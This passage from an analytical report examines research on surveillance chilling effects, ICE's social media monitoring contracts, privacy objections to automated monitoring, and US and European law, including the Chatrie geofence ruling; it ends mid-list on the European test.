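These explanations can all be partly true. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, Penney said four things strengthen the chilling effect: being observed, uncertainty, how personally the threat is aimed, and the power of whoever is behind it.

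### What researchers have measured

Much of the evidence comes from studies of what happened after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The documents revealed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting data from large internet companies. Penney examined what happened to the readership of Wikipedia articles about terrorism, and Marthews and Tucker (2015), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, did the same for Google searches. Stoycheff (2016), in *Under Surveillance*, and Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, each ran an experiment that reminded people of surveillance and observed their response.

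| Study | What it measured | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penney | Reading | Monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles, January 2012 to August 2014 | Immediate fall of just under 25 percent, leaving out the article on Hamas |
| Marthews and Tucker | Searching | 282 search terms in 11 countries during 2013 | Fall of roughly 10 percent for terms likely to cause trouble with the government |
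| Stoycheff | Stated willingness to speak | 255 people | Many became less willing to voice a minority view |
| Karpa | Refusing to answer survey questions | 5,025 people in Kazakhstan | Refusals rose by 3.3 percentage points |

None of the four measured what people actually posted.

### Wikipedia articles about terrorism

Penney chose articles that matched the terrorism terms, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", on a list of keywords that DHS used to monitor social media. He fitted one trend line to the monthly views before June 2013 and another to the views afterwards to estimate both the immediate drop and any change in the trend.

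The evidence for a lasting effect depends on leaving out the article on Hamas, which usually had about 72,000 views a month but had 1.2 million in July 2014, during the Gaza war. With it included, views of all 48 articles fell by more than 30 percent in June 2013 and then resumed their slow rise. Without it, views fell by just under 25 percent and went from rising by about 41,000 a month to falling by 26,000 a month. Leaving it out is reasonable, since the war clearly caused the surge.

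Total views of English Wikipedia also fell by about 15 percent in June 2013. Penney subtracted this and attributed the remaining 10 points to the revelations. He also compared the 30 most sensitive terrorism articles with others that should not have worried anyone. The terrorism articles lost 26 percent of their views. Articles on security agencies, excluding two with extreme swings, lost 19 percent, and those on infrastructure lost 2 percent.

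The 19 percent fall could be real, although Penney treats it as no effect because it wasn't statistically significant. The contrast became clearer when he corrected for the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other, with a fall of 25 percent for the terrorism articles and 7 percent for the security articles.

The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent many readers to articles about terrorism, so some of the fall in June may be a return to normal. The data also count page views, not people, and do not record which country readers were in or whether they found the same information elsewhere.

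Penney doubts that fear of prosecution explains the fall, because there was no sign of anyone being punished for reading Wikipedia. He also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, which was higher than their ratings of how likely they were to get into trouble but below the midpoint.

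### Google searches

Marthews and Tucker combined terms from the DHS list with embarrassing personal topics and Google's most popular searches of 2013. Almost 6,000 online workers each rated one term, partly on how likely it was to get someone into trouble with the US government or with a friend.

After the revelations, searches for terms with an above-average risk of getting the user into trouble with the government fell relative to other terms. The fall was about two points overall and just over three in the United States, on an index that runs from 0 to 100 and averaged 13. The percentage fall is less certain. The 2015 paper gives roughly 10 percent, but in a summary published in Wittes's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (2014), Tucker put the American fall at around 5 percent. Some press coverage claimed that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words,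 which StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called a "wild exaggeration".

A search term could also rate "above average" for government trouble and still have a low rating, since the average was 1.55 out of 5. The DHS list includes innocent words such as "agriculture". Google reports only relative search volumes, so nobody can work out how many searches disappeared.

In the United States, searches fell for terms that might cause trouble with the government, but not clearly for terms that might cause trouble with a friend. This gives some support to the idea that people feared punishment. In the other ten countries, searches for both kinds of terms fell, which suggests a broader unease about being watched.

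Penney told Hendrix that the Google researchers had reproduced his Wikipedia findings, although he wrote in his 2016 article that his study built on theirs. The two studies support each other, but they examine the same event and use many topics from the same government list, so they could share errors. A more independent test would use a different event. Penney says he and Danielle Citron have since found a similar effect in Google and Wikipedia data after the US Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision removed the constitutional right to abortion. That decision also changed what the law allowed, so people may have avoided the subject for reasons other than fear of being watched.

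### Experiments with reminders

Stoycheff tested whether surveillance strengthens the "spiral of silence", the tendency of people to keep quiet when they think most others disagree with them. According to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*, she showed participants an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes in Iraq. Participants who supported surveillance, and to a lesser extent those who merely tolerated it, were more willing to speak when they thought they were in the majority and less willing when they thought they were in the minority. These two groups made up most of the sample.

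This is what the conformity explanation predicts. It also means that a monitoring system may change the speech of people who say they don't object to it. But 255 participants is a small sample for an effect that depends on the combination of the reminder, the person's attitude and their view of majority opinion. Participants also only said whether they would comment on an invented post, and people may act differently with a real one.

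In a much larger experiment, Karpa randomly assigned people in Kazakhstan to read a standard introduction, a reminder that the government might be able to see online activity, or an assurance that encryption protected their answers. They then answered questions about protest, Western sanctions against Russia and the war in Ukraine, plus one harmless question about working long hours.

About 31 percent of people in the control group refused to answer a typical sensitive question. The reminder raised this by 3.3 percentage points, or about a tenth. It had no effect on the harmless question, which suggests that people were responding to the political content. Refusals rose most clearly on the question of whether protest is justified. The increase was only marginally significant on the question about the war and not statistically significant on the one about sanctions.

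Refusals to answer can also distort measured public opinion. The share of people calling the war unjustified was about four points lower after the reminder, and the share calling it justified was almost one point higher. An official who counted only the answers would have overestimated support for the war.

The assurance of privacy made no measurable difference, which suggests that a city can't undo a chilling effect just by telling people their data are safe. Respondents may not have believed the assurance, or may have found it less striking than the reminder, so the result doesn't rule out that better protections would help.

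People who followed foreign media normally refused to answer fewer questions than others, but the reminder raised their refusals by about 6 points, compared with 1 point for everyone else. Karpa suggests that they know better which opinions are risky, but also that the others may already have been refusing so often that their refusals could not rise much. Kazakhstan represses journalists and activists, so the size of the effect may be quite different in a democracy.

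### Non-citizens at American universities

Two American lawsuits provide evidence from people who faced far greater risks than Wikipedia readers. In 2025 the US government began arresting and trying to deport non-citizen students and academics who had spoken up for Palestinians. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association sued in AAUP v. Rubio.

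At the trial in July 2025, academics described what they had given up. Nadje Al-Ali, a German citizen and professor at Brown University, testified that she had cancelled research travel to the Middle East and dropped a planned article criticising Hamas. Her decision to drop the article shows how fear can spread to speech the government was not trying to discourage. In September 2025 Judge William Young ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, by targeting non-citizens for their political views. In January 2026 he ordered a remedy for members of the two associations.

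In October 2025, the United Auto Workers, which represents many graduate students, and two other unions sued in New York to challenge the monitoring of visa holders' social media (UAW v. State Department). According to their complaint, over 60 percent of surveyed UAW members who knew of the programme had changed what they did online or elsewhere because of it, as had over 80 percent of the non-citizens among them. For members of the Communications Workers of America, the figures were over 30 percent overall and over 40 percent among non-citizens.

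These percentages are far higher than those in the experiments, but the two sets are not comparable. They cover only people who knew about the programme and chose to answer, and the unions needed evidence of harm for their case. The AAUP witnesses were few, and the plaintiffs selected them, but they testified under oath about specific decisions, and government lawyers could question them.

The evidence in both cases also fits Penney's view that the effect grows as a threat becomes more personal. Similarly, Marthews and Tucker (2017) argue in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* that an older form of surveillance, a police car by the road, signals interest in a particular driver far more strongly than a mass data programme does. However, non-citizens faced arrests and deportation threats along with the monitoring, so neither case can show how much monitoring alone would have silenced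 them.

### Objections to the evidence

Surveys may overstate how much surveillance changes behaviour because, as sceptics point out, people often say they care about privacy and then behave as if they don't. This could apply to the unions' surveys and to one by PEN, an American writers' organisation, in which 28 percent of the writers who responded said they had curtailed or avoided some online activities for fear of surveillance. It is less of a problem for the Wikipedia and Google studies, which recorded what people did instead of asking them.

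The effect did not fade during 2013, as it might have if people had got used to being watched. Marthews and Tucker's estimate for American searches was about the same in the five weeks after the revelations as over the rest of the year, and their estimate for other countries was slightly larger over the longer period. But their data end in December 2013 and Penney's in August 2014, so neither study shows whether the effect lasted for years.

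A harder objection is that news coverage, not monitoring, changed people's behaviour. Marthews and Tucker tried to rule this out by adding the number of news stories about Snowden and the NSA to their analysis, and their estimates stayed the same to three decimal places. But this check could not have settled the matter, because the number of stories was the same for every search term in a given country and week, so it couldn't explain why searches for some terms fell more than searches for others.

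The surveillance had already gone on for years, so the studies measured the effect of it becoming widely known. The experiments similarly tested the effect of reminding people about surveillance. This limits what the studies can show about a monitoring system that residents have never heard of. The effect still matters for a city, because a system that leads to visits and arrests will not stay secret for long.

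Would-be attackers are so rare that they can account for almost none of the nearly 700,000 views the Wikipedia articles lost in the month of the revelations. Supporters of monitoring may argue that deterrence is the purpose, and that the system has worked if someone stops looking up bomb-making because he fears detection. A city could claim that benefit only with separate evidence that fewer people were preparing violence.

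### What a city could measure

A city that adopts monitoring could learn more than these studies showed by comparing itself with a similar city that hasn't. Penney had no true control group, since NSA surveillance could affect anyone online.

The measurements should start at least a year before a city adopts the system, so that researchers don't mistake changes caused by elections and holidays for effects of the monitoring. Researchers could track how many people post about policing, protest and local politics, how many delete old posts or make their accounts private, and how many attend lawful demonstrations. For comparison, they should also track posts about topics that nobody has reason to avoid.

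Suppose that posts criticising the police fall by 15 percent after the city announces its system, while posts about football fall by 5 percent, a difference of 10 percentage points. If the same difference in the comparison city is 3 points, the announcement may explain the remaining 7. Researchers should make this calculation for both the date the system starts and the date residents learn of it, because a change that appears only after residents learn of the system suggests that publicity caused it.

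Researchers could add an experiment like Karpa's to surveys, in which a random half of the respondents read a description of the city's system before answering questions about local politics. They would need about 3,800 people in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 30 to 33 percent on one question. An ordinary survey of 1,000 residents would probably miss an effect of that size, and the city might wrongly report that there was none.

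An average can also hide a large effect on a small group. If non-citizens make up a tenth of the people who post about politics and a third of them stop, the total number of people posting falls by only about 3 percent. The survey should therefore include extra people from groups that have reason to expect police attention and report their results separately.

Counting posts is a form of social media monitoring, and residents who fear the police may not want a second group reading their posts. An independent university team could keep only weekly totals by subject, delete the posts and give the police only the totals. The survey doesn't require any posts, but it has to begin before residents hear about the system. Cities that bought their software quietly, as Boston did, have already missed the chance to ask people how freely they spoke beforehand.

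## Weighing the privacy and civil-liberties objections

Critics of monitoring make four main objections: public posts reveal more in bulk than individually, use of the system will spread, its errors and scrutiny affect some people more than others, and people cannot contest a secret judgement that may depend on whom they know. Supporters have a serious reply to each.

### Reading one post and collecting thousands

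Suppose a woman posts a map of her Tuesday evening run, asks where to park near the dialysis clinic, thanks her mosque for a meal and complains from an airport that her flight is late. She is happy for strangers to read any one of these posts. But someone who reads all four knows where she runs, that she or someone close to her probably has kidney disease, what her religion is, and that she is away this week.

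One objection to collecting a person's public posts is that she never chose to disclose the facts in them together, and that an authority with powers of arrest can do more with those facts than a neighbour can. If so, the fact that each post is public doesn't settle whether the authority may collect them all.

Combining posts reveals more than reading them separately, since four points in a phone's location record are usually enough to single out its owner. Authorities also add data that people never posted. University of Michigan's *Understanding ICE Surveillance* (2026) describes a database in which ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, pools personal information from federal agencies, state and local governments and private companies. According to Kiowa County Press' *How ICE's plan to monitor social media 24/7 threatens privacy*, social media content can now be stored with location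 and biometric data in the same system.

Supporters reply that anyone may read public posts, and that a curious stranger could read through the woman's account in an evening. They add that people read fewer posts when software screens them first. In the city whose software raised 5,000 false alerts a day, staff would never open the 99.9 percent of posts that it didn't flag. An officer browsing by hand might read far more about one person, and for a worse reason.

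This is a good reply to objections about reading posts, but it doesn't address storage. The stranger cannot read a million people's posts and keep them for years. If the software deletes each unflagged post within minutes, the woman loses little privacy. If it keeps them, an officer can search for her name next year for a reason nobody has thought of yet. A city that relies on this reply should be able to say how long it keeps unflagged posts.

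The reply is also weaker for people who trigger an alert, because reviewers then look at more of their posts. The drummer and others whose posts raise false alarms bear much of the loss of privacy.

### Why monitoring spreads to protest and criticism

Purpose expansion is the use of a system for aims beyond the one for which an authority approved it. Critics expect it for these reasons:

1. Attacks are rare, so a system that looks for them finds nothing real on most days.
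2. Protest and criticism are common, public and easy to find.
3. Officials often want to know about them, sometimes for good reasons such as planning road closures.
4. Adding a search term costs almost nothing.

None of these premises requires bad intentions. Tucson's police went on to use their phone-location tools against cigarette thieves, which many residents would probably accept. The department's monitoring of protests is more troubling. Jezebel's *Big Brother Is Watching Your Online Criticism of ICE Crackdowns* describes briefings at a Louisiana fusion centre on public sentiment about immigration raids. American states set up fusion centres after the September 2001 attacks to share intelligence. Some of the briefings noted that Reddit users accused agents of racial profiling.

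Supporters reply that rules and audits can hold a system to its purpose. A contract can list the permitted uses, the software can log every search, and an auditor can check the log against the list. DHS, ICE's parent department, states in its slides *DPIAC Social Media* that each use of social media must be linked to the agency's mission and its authority to carry out that mission. ICE is a useful test of the supporters' argument because it put its purpose, its restrictions and its right to audit in writing.

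### What ICE asked contractors to do

On 1 December 2026 the Christian Science Monitor and the Investigations Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, published an investigation of ICE's monitoring plans. Their main document is a work statement from May 2025. ICE sent it to companies with *Threat Mitigation and Monitoring* (2025), a notice in which the agency asked small businesses whether they could do the work, so the statement is evidence of what ICE wanted.

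*ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes ICE's stated aim of finding "potential threats and dangerous activities that can disrupt" its lawful work. *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (YAC News, 2026) lists nine platforms that contractors were to watch in real time: Facebook, X, Instagram, Flickr, Snapchat, Bluesky, LinkedIn, Reddit and Pinterest. The contractors were to summarise "negative references to ICE" every day and sort posts about the agency by whether they were favourable, hostile or neither. They were also to follow how often a user posted, on what subjects and in what mood, potentially for months. *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the plans also included facial recognition, location finding, searches for deleted posts and psychological profiles.

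Much of this was already in ICE's *Request for Proposal (RFP) 70CMSW20R00000002* (2020), from President Trump's first term. ICE asked for the total number of negative references, psychological profiles, and a way to locate people "beyond standard geo-tagging". A later ICE draft repeats these requests almost word for word. It is undated, but its security terms are from October 2024, and its list of platforms still includes Vine, a video app that had closed years earlier. Sweetspot's *Threat Risk & Monitoring Services* also records a request asking companies for information by 6 January 2025, two weeks before President Biden left office.

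ICE also copied its justification. In both the 2020 request and the later draft, it wrote that threats had increased "over the last two years". Threats may have risen in both periods, but the repeated wording suggests that ICE didn't reconsider the case for monitoring before renewing it.

These documents show that ICE asked for a count of criticism from the start of the contract. That differs from the usual fear, which is that officials will buy a system to find threats and later turn it on critics. Officials could defend the count, since a total identifies nobody and a rise in hostility might come before a rise in threats. Tracking one user's emotions for months is much harder to defend on those grounds.

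The draft limits the contractor to sources open to the public and forbids it to contact the people who posted, impersonate anyone or get around access controls. ICE can audit the contractor's tools and expects to do so monthly, quarterly and yearly. However, these rules mostly govern how the contractor collects posts, and do little to limit whose posts it collects or on what subject. A contractor that counted every rude remark about ICE would pass the audit, because ICE had asked for the count. Some requests would also be hard to meet under these restrictions. For example, ICE wanted to know which websites people had visited before making a threat, but public posts would seldom reveal this.

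ICE adopted a narrower rule in an August 2025 privacy assessment, where it states that its monitoring tools search for threat-based keywords, according to YAC News. If contractors follow this rule, they should miss most ordinary criticism, and an auditor could check by comparing the keywords with the posts in the daily reports. But the assessment also lets ICE's Office of Professional Responsibility, which usually investigates misconduct by ICE staff, run one-off searches on members of the public it is targeting. People whose posts are collected receive no direct notice, and they can avoid collection only by not posting or by restricting who can see their posts.

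In September 2025, ICE hired the Virginia firm Amivero under an order worth up to $8.19 million over three years, according to HigherGov (2025), a contracts database, which estimates that the order pays for about 16 full-time staff. The previous contractor, Barbaricum, had a maximum of $6.03 million over five and a half years, and its invoices for 2020 to 2023 show the equivalent of two to four full-time staff, according to HigherGov. The maximum spending per year therefore rose from about $1.1 million to $2.7 million. The contract data don't show which items from the work statement the final order includes.

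### What ICE is known to have done

| Activity | What ICE requested or authorised | Public evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Daily reports on threats | Requested in 2020 and 2025 | Contractors produce them, according to the Wall Street Journal |
| Counts or summaries of negative references | Requested in 2020 and 2025 | No documented example |
| Psychological profiles | Requested in 2020 and 2025 | No documented example |
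| Locating people who post | Requested in 2020 and 2025 | Agents have found critics in person, but it is unclear how |
| Files on individuals, with workplace and Social Security number | Requested in the later draft | Contractors produce them, according to the Wall Street Journal |
| One-off searches on members of the public | Authorised in August 2025 | Number unknown |

The Currency's *How ICE is weaponizing social media against its critics* republished the opening of an August 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation that drew on federal documents, contractors and former agents. It reports that the programme caught up US citizens and activist groups that tell residents about nearby ICE activity. Such a group may never threaten anyone, but its warnings could easily count as disrupting the agency's work. DHS has also used subpoenas to try to make platforms identify anonymous users, with mixed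 success, according to Talking Points Memo's *REVEALED* (2026).

In January 2026, a New York man sent a critical email to the then head of ICE. Federal officials later acknowledged that agents had tracked him to his house, an airport and a hotel to question him about it, according to *DHS defends investigating agency critics and giving them warning notices* (Joffe-Block, 2026). This is strong evidence that ICE pursued a critic, but weak evidence about its social media monitoring, because he had written to the agency directly.

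The other case did begin with a post. In June 2026 two agents visited Paigelynne Gonyea while she was working at a polling site in Syracuse, New York. They gave her a written warning about an Instagram post that named the agent who had shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, and asked her to delete it and sign the notice. She refused. DHS later alleged that she had published the agent's home address, which she denies, and she has filed a records request for the evidence. *ICE Office Of Professional Responsibility Ditches ICE Oversight* (Cushing, 2026) quotes a Wired report that the only post she could find credited a newspaper with identifying him. Officers had reason to worry about their colleague's safety if DHS is right, but if Gonyea is right, agents visited a poll worker during an election because she had repeated a newspaper's report. Maxwell reports that she has not faced charges.

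The department denies that it is trying to "squash" free speech or conducting mass surveillance, and says its subpoenas came from investigations into threats against officers and the publication of their personal details. It says assaults on officers have risen 1,300 percent and death threats 8,000 percent since President Trump returned to office, but it withheld the yearly number of death threats when reporters asked for it. An 8,000 percent rise is an 81-fold increase, which could mean going from two threats to 162 or from 50 to 4,050, and those totals would call for very different responses.

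Even the lower number could justify looking for threats, but not recording criticism that contains none. Jeramie Scott, a lawyer at a privacy group, argues in EPIC's *Inside ICE's plan to monitor 'all social media activities'* that ICE appears to be using threats as an excuse to pursue people who say things it dislikes. Lauren Regan, who has represented several people investigated over their posts, told the Journal that the cases she had seen involved nothing close to a true threat. But her clients are not a random sample, and people who made real threats may have gone to other lawyers.

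The evidence partly supports the objection. ICE asked for information about criticism, and its agents confronted at least one man over a critical email. Public evidence does not yet show whether contractors' monitoring leads agents to people who have only criticised the agency. Rules that hold the system to its purpose don't answer the objection in this case, mainly because the purpose was so broad. Requiring the monitoring to serve the agency's mission doesn't help much either, since officials can describe almost any interest in public opinion as protecting operations.

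### Monitoring by Dutch municipalities

In the Netherlands, social media monitoring spread without a large contract. *Black box van gemeentelijke online monitoring* (2021), by Bantema, Westers and colleagues, examined how Dutch municipalities followed social media to maintain public order. It found that officials knew little about the legal limits on this monitoring and that some used fake accounts.

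The findings added to a debate about what a mayor may do online. In November 2021, after a teenager urged people in a Telegram group to come out and riot, the mayor of Utrecht ordered him to stop posting online calls for disorder or pay 2,500 euros. A court annulled the order in 2023 because the mayor had no power to restrict speech in this way. The case concerned the mayor's response to the message and doesn't show that municipal monitoring found it.

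An auditor could read ICE's work statement and object to it, but a Dutch official using a phone and a false name may leave no record of what he looked for or why. This gives some support to defenders of formal systems, because software that logs every search is easier to supervise than a dozen employees browsing on their own, provided someone outside the department reads the log.

### Unequal errors and unequal attention

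The third objection is that software makes more mistakes about some people's speech, as classifiers do with African American English, and that officials often choose to watch minorities and activists. A perfectly fair classifier would fix only the first problem, because officials would still choose whom to watch. Boston's police, for example, searched for "ummah" and "#blacklivesmatter". The Brennan Center reports that ICE used social media to follow the campaigns of Migrant Justice, a farm workers' group in Vermont, and to locate members for arrest.

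Supporters correctly reply that human policing has the same faults and that software is easier to test. A tester can run 10,000 harmless posts through a program twice, changing only the dialect the second time, and count the extra alerts. Nobody can run this test on an officer's hunches, and officers may not know they are biased.

The reply depends on someone running the test. In the later draft, ICE asked for statistics on threats by type and target, posts by platform and negative references. It did not ask for the share of alerts that were wrong, or for error rates by language or group. Software can also apply the same mistake to every post in a city within a day, while a biased officer affects only the people on his beat.

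Software with the same error rate everywhere can still lead to unequal treatment if the city monitors some districts more heavily. Suppose the false-positive rate is 0.1 percent per post in two districts with 10,000 residents each. Because officials expect trouble in the first district, the city collects 50 posts per resident there and five per resident in the second. The first district gets 500 false alerts and the second gets 50, yet a vendor could truthfully report that the software treats both districts alike. To find this difference, an auditor has to compare alerts per resident and ask why the city collected more posts in one district.

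Officials may have a good reason to monitor the first district more closely, such as a series of recent attacks there. But the number of alerts does not by itself justify the extra attention, because it partly results from their decision to collect more posts there.

### Contacts and secret scores

The fourth objection is that monitoring systems treat a person's connections to a suspect as evidence and keep the result secret, so the person has no chance to explain them. People don't choose their relatives, and users of many platforms have little control over who follows them. Someone who shares a surname, a mosque or a group chat with a suspect may have done nothing to invite suspicion.

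ICE's documents list "empathy or affiliation with a group which has violent tendencies" among the signs that a person who makes threats may carry them out. ICE also asked contractors for link analysis showing whether someone may be associated with other potential threats. If the contractor cannot fully identify a person who posted a threat, it should also supply the names of possible relatives and associates. These steps can help an investigator find someone dangerous, but they also put people in the file who never posted anything.

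If analysts also looked at 20 contacts of each of the 10,000 people flagged in the city with ten attackers, and few of those contacts overlapped, they would examine about 200,000 more accounts, equal to a fifth of the city's population.

Supporters reply that an alert only starts an inquiry. Police have always asked who a suspect's friends are, some attackers have accomplices, and telling people about their scores would warn the guilty as well as the innocent. If an analyst looks at an account for a minute, finds nothing and deletes the record, the person hardly needs a right to contest it.

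Not every case gets a good inquiry. Police arrested the 13-year-old in Tennessee within hours, and the Fresno councillor learned of his house's rating only because he asked. A bad score can also affect what the inquiry finds, since an officer who expects danger may read an ambiguous joke as a threat.

ICE's draft includes one useful safeguard. With each file on an individual, the contractor must summarise how it identified the person, so a careful agent could notice that the contractor had found the wrong one. But the person isn't shown this explanation. Gonyea knows about the warning and can ask for the evidence, while someone who appears only in a contractor's file doesn't know there is anything to request.

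Secrecy is easiest to justify while an investigation is active and someone might escape or destroy evidence, and much harder once police have decided that the person is harmless, particularly if they keep the person's score.

### If the software made no errors

If the software flagged all ten attackers in the city and nobody else, the complaint about unequal error rates would disappear. Most of the fourth objection would too, because the system would no longer confuse an attacker with his cousin. A flagged person might still object to being punished for something he had not yet done, and he would need a way to challenge how the police acted on a correct alert.

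The first objection would remain even if the software were perfect. The city would still have to collect a million people's posts to find ten people, and anyone who searched the archive could still learn from the woman's four posts what her religion was and that her house was empty. Deleting unflagged posts immediately would remove most of this problem, and the city could do that more confidently with perfect software because it would never need to go back for something it had missed.

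Even if every alert were correct, attention would still be unequal if officials used the software only on certain districts or groups. Attackers elsewhere would escape notice, and the alerts would seem to confirm that the people being watched were the dangerous ones.

More accurate software would strengthen the second objection. Current software misses sarcasm and misreads dialect, which gives critics of the government some accidental protection. Accurate software would let officials find whatever they searched for, including every negative reference to their own agency.

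## Applying the law and setting safeguards

US law restricts how police obtain phone locations far more than how they read public posts. European law restricts both and bans some predictions about individuals. None of these laws guarantees that a system works, so a city also needs its own safeguards.

### Chatrie v. United States

On 20 May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police couldn't identify him, but camera footage showed him apparently talking on a phone. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over records of the phones in a given area at a given time. This one was directed at Google and covered a circle with a radius of 150 metres. Google's Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes. The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) describes the three-step request.

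| Step | What Google supplied | Users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positions inside the circle over one hour, without names | 19 |
| 2 | Positions anywhere over two hours, without names | 9 |
| 3 | Names, email addresses and phone numbers | 3 |

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery. The other two apparently had nothing to do with the robbery, according to Lopez's *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning* (2026).

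On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled by six votes to three that police had carried out a search when they obtained Chatrie's location data, so the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches applies. The Court had already held in Carpenter v. United States (2018) that obtaining seven days of phone-mast records is a search. Google's data was more revealing than those records because it placed a phone within about 20 metres, some 720 times a day. The records in Carpenter placed a phone in an area of at least an eighth of a square mile, about 101 times a day.

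Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, rejected the government's argument that two hours of data reveal little. She wrote that two hours can show who visited a psychiatrist or attended a political rally, and that a search that finds nothing private is still a search. The government also argued that users had chosen to switch the service on. Kagan replied that Google had pressed them to, in some cases warning that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise, and that people don't give the police a record of their movements by using ordinary phone services.

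Justice Samuel Alito dissented, partly because the data covered a short period around a public place. He also pointed out that police can't repeat this procedure because Google now keeps the data on users' phones. But many other apps still collect locations, as NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes, and the ruling should normally require a warrant for their records too.

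In Chatrie, the Court did not decide whether the geofence warrant was valid. A judge may issue a warrant only if it describes the search precisely and there is probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will find evidence of a crime. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, describe several ways to apply these requirements to a geofence. A strict court could demand probable cause to suspect everyone in the area, which would rule out most such warrants. A more permissive court could allow a warrant on the grounds that everyone there is either a suspect or a possible witness. Police investigating one broken window at a protest might then obtain the locations of thousands of people.

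Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have ruled the last two steps unlawful because the officers, not a judge, chose which phones to examine more closely. They had first asked for the additional data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

Some lower courts have gone further. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the Fourth Amendment prohibits geofence warrants altogether. *3rd party doctrine* (Cushing, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a second federal judge in Mississippi had upheld the rejection of four FBI applications for "tower dumps", records of every phone that connected to a particular mast.

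Chatrie himself may gain nothing, because courts usually admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant, even if the warrant later proves invalid. Lopez also warns that judges will mostly consider these searches when they have found evidence against the defendant, which makes it harder for judges to give full weight to everyone else's privacy. In *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail* (Macdonald, 2026), computer scientist Jason Hong calls the warrant requirement "a pretty low bar" because judges approve most applications.

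A warrant is harder to get for early warning, because a city that wants to watch for attacks in general has no particular crime to name in its application. But police may search without a warrant in an emergency, so the ruling shouldn't stop them from locating someone who has just announced an attack.

### Buying the same data

An agency that subscribes to a tool like Webloc can search a chosen area for location data without asking a judge. According to Resch's *Surveillance for Sale*, no court appeared to have squarely decided by the summer of 2026 whether buying such data is a search. Agencies rely on the fact that Carpenter and Chatrie both concerned orders to hand over data, whereas a broker sells it willingly.

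Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology compares agencies buying location data to police paying a landlord for a spare key to your home. The comparison is imperfect, because a landlord has no right to sell your key, while an app's terms may permit it to sell your location to many buyers. But if people keep their constitutional protection when they use a weather app, it is hard to see why a payment to the company should remove it, as Laperruque and Ringrose argue. They don't expect the courts to settle the question soon. Agencies buy the data secretly, so the people affected rarely learn that they have something to challenge.

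Title II of the U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026) would stop federal law enforcement agencies from buying personal data from brokers. The House passed an earlier version of Title II, according to POGO's *FISA Reform Needs to Happen Now*. Reformers hoped to attach the new version to the renewal of Section 702, a foreign-intelligence surveillance law, but the House failed to pass even a short extension on 11 June, as Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports. Section 702 lapsed the next day. The reform bill was still pending on 4 August, according to Lopez, and will expire if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

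Montana was the first state to restrict government purchases of sensitive data, according to EFF, a digital-rights group. Since October 2025, state and local agencies there have needed a warrant, an investigative subpoena or the person's consent to buy such data, as palabra's *A New Data Privacy Law In Montana Aims to Protect Everyone* explains. A state law can't bind federal agencies such as ICE. A city elsewhere can adopt the same rule in its purchasing policy without waiting for the state legislature.

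### Public posts and the right to sue

Chatrie does little to protect public posts. Kagan reasoned that phone users don't share their location in the normal sense of wanting someone else to see it. That reasoning doesn't fit most public posts, which people do want others to see. American courts generally hold that people can't expect privacy in what they knowingly show the public, so police can read such posts without a warrant. A lawyer could argue that years of collected posts, like a record of someone's movements, reveal far more than any single post, but the Supreme Court has not accepted that argument for public posts.

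The First Amendment offers stronger protection, but mainly against what officials do after reading a post. Counterman v. Colorado (2023) concerned a man who had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he didn't know. The Supreme Court held that to convict someone of making a threat, prosecutors must prove that the speaker was at least reckless, meaning he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as a threat of violence. It is not enough to show that a reasonable person would find the words threatening.

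If it never occurred to the drummer that anyone would take "set the square on fire" literally, he is not guilty of making a threat. If frightened neighbours had told him they took it literally and he posted it again, prosecutors would have a better case. A classifier that scores only the words can't provide this evidence of his state of mind. Calls for violence, such as the post about burning down the town hall, fall under a separate test from Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969), which lets the government punish them only if the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Neither ruling stops an officer from reading the post or visiting the person who wrote it.

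American courts may dismiss lawsuits from people who object only to the monitoring itself. In Laird v. Tatum (1972), political activists sued over the US Army's collection of information about civilians, saying that it discouraged them from speaking. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four because they had shown no specific harm or threat of harm beyond this chilling effect. In Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), the Court added that people can't gain the right to sue by spending money to avoid surveillance they merely fear. Studies of chilling effects may therefore persuade a city council more easily than an American court.

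A person has a more concrete injury if agents have visited them or demanded their name from a platform. The plaintiffs in the First Amendment lawsuit over ICE's monitoring of its online critics will probably have to show such an injury before a court decides whether the monitoring is lawful. Krištopaitytė described the lawsuit as pending on 2 December 2026.

### The European human-rights test

The European Court of Human Rights is more willing to hear complaints about surveillance itself. In Roman Zakharov v. Russia (2015), it accepted that people can sometimes challenge a secret surveillance law without proving that anyone used it against them. It has also held that public information can fall within private life once authorities systematically collect and store it. A government that interferes with private life has to satisfy three requirements:

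- Legality: a published law must allow the monitoring and limit officials' discretion clearly enough for people to foresee when it might affect them.
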